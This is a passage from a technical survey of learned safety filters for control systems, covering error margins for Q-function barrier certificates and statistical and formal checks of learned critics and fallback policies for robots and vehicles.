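The extra margin $D$ grows quickly as $\rho$ approaches 1. With an error of $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is 0.1 at $\rho=0.5$, 0.9 at $\rho=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\rho=0.99$. At $\rho=1$ the formula no longer applies, because the system may never recover from an error. Each step can then lose another $2\varepsilon$, and the losses add up without limit. The braking car has this problem because it can't reverse. If it is parked slightly beyond an imaginary stricter wall, it stays there, so no barrier for the car satisfies the condition with $\rho<1$.

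This is one reason why the reinforcement learning version of the method has no such guarantee, since it learns the best achievable worst margin, for which $\rho$ is 1. The other reason is that the update for this value is not a contraction, so the learning error cannot be bounded in advance. The results in the table come from this version, including the five violations with the third controller.

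A second version does have a guarantee. It learns from a trusted controller that reaches a safe final region from some set of starting states. The network for $Q$ must satisfy two conditions, each to within an error of $\varepsilon$. The controller's own actions must score well enough, and no action may score better than the state it leads to. The required margin is $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. In the vehicle study, $\rho$ was 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.083, so the required margin was 0.184, and He and colleagues used 0.2.

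The evidence for $\varepsilon=0.083$ is weaker than the theorem. The conditions held at all the training samples, and the paper extends this to other states using Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. But that argument needs independent samples that played no part in training. The trusted controller also limits the safe set. It got stuck at an obstacle from one starting state, and the filter that learned from it could not help the vehicle there. The version trained with reinforcement learning found a way around.

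Oh and colleagues prove a weaker result for the robust Q-CBF. If no small change to the disturbance network's parameters would make its pushes more harmful, as measured by $Q$, then an action that passes the test against this network also passes against every network with similar parameters. The result doesn't cover very different pushes or errors in $Q$ itself.

### Checking a critic after training

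In practice, nobody knows the largest error of a neural network. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an action-value filter that kept a simulated humanoid robot safe in 99.95% of runs on one task. They still describe their critic as a practical estimate, not a certificate, because of its discount and approximation errors.

Statistical tests can provide some of the missing assurance. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which estimates a trained predictor's errors from examples outside its training data. The paper uses these estimates to bound the gap between a state's learned safety value and the safety that the learned policy achieves from that state. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to find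 a threshold $\delta$ such that, with high confidence, only a small fraction of the states with learned values above $\delta$ are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts $\delta$ from every learned value, which shrinks the safe set but leaves the value function's slopes unchanged.

A simpler test is to fix a threshold, draw 688 states at random from those with values above it, and run the fallback policy from each. If the policy failed from more than 1% of such states, the chance of seeing no failures would be below $0.99^{688}\approx0.001$. Seeing no failures therefore supports a failure rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence.

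This 1% applies to randomly drawn states. If a filter lets the task policy go up to the boundary, the system may spend much of its time there, where errors matter most, so the failure rate can be higher. The test also checks only states and the fallback policy. Checking the values of other actions requires drawing actions as well and following each with the fallback policy.

One can calibrate the model instead of the critic. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction to learned dynamics and then computes which states the system could reach. In the bound for $V$, this amounts to estimating $\varepsilon_f$ with a stated probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) cautions that such guarantees are probabilistic and that the calibrated set can differ a lot from the full set of reachable states.

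Known dynamics allow stronger checks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) formally verifies a learned state value for a fixed fallback policy. The proof uses a neural approximation of how the system moves under that policy, so it still needs an allowance for any error in the approximation. The paper suggests basing this allowance on a Lipschitz constant, as in the bound for $V$.

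A controller can also run its checks while it operates. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel and looks for one that keeps the system within its limits over the next few moments. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* simulates a single learned fallback policy until it reaches a small set of states where a simple controller is provably safe. The learned policy needs no certificate, because the simulation shows whether it works from the present state. If the policy is poor, fewer states pass this check, but those that do are still safe. The method was safe in every test, including one on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. However, the proof assumes the dynamics are known exactly, so an error in the model could make an unsafe state pass.
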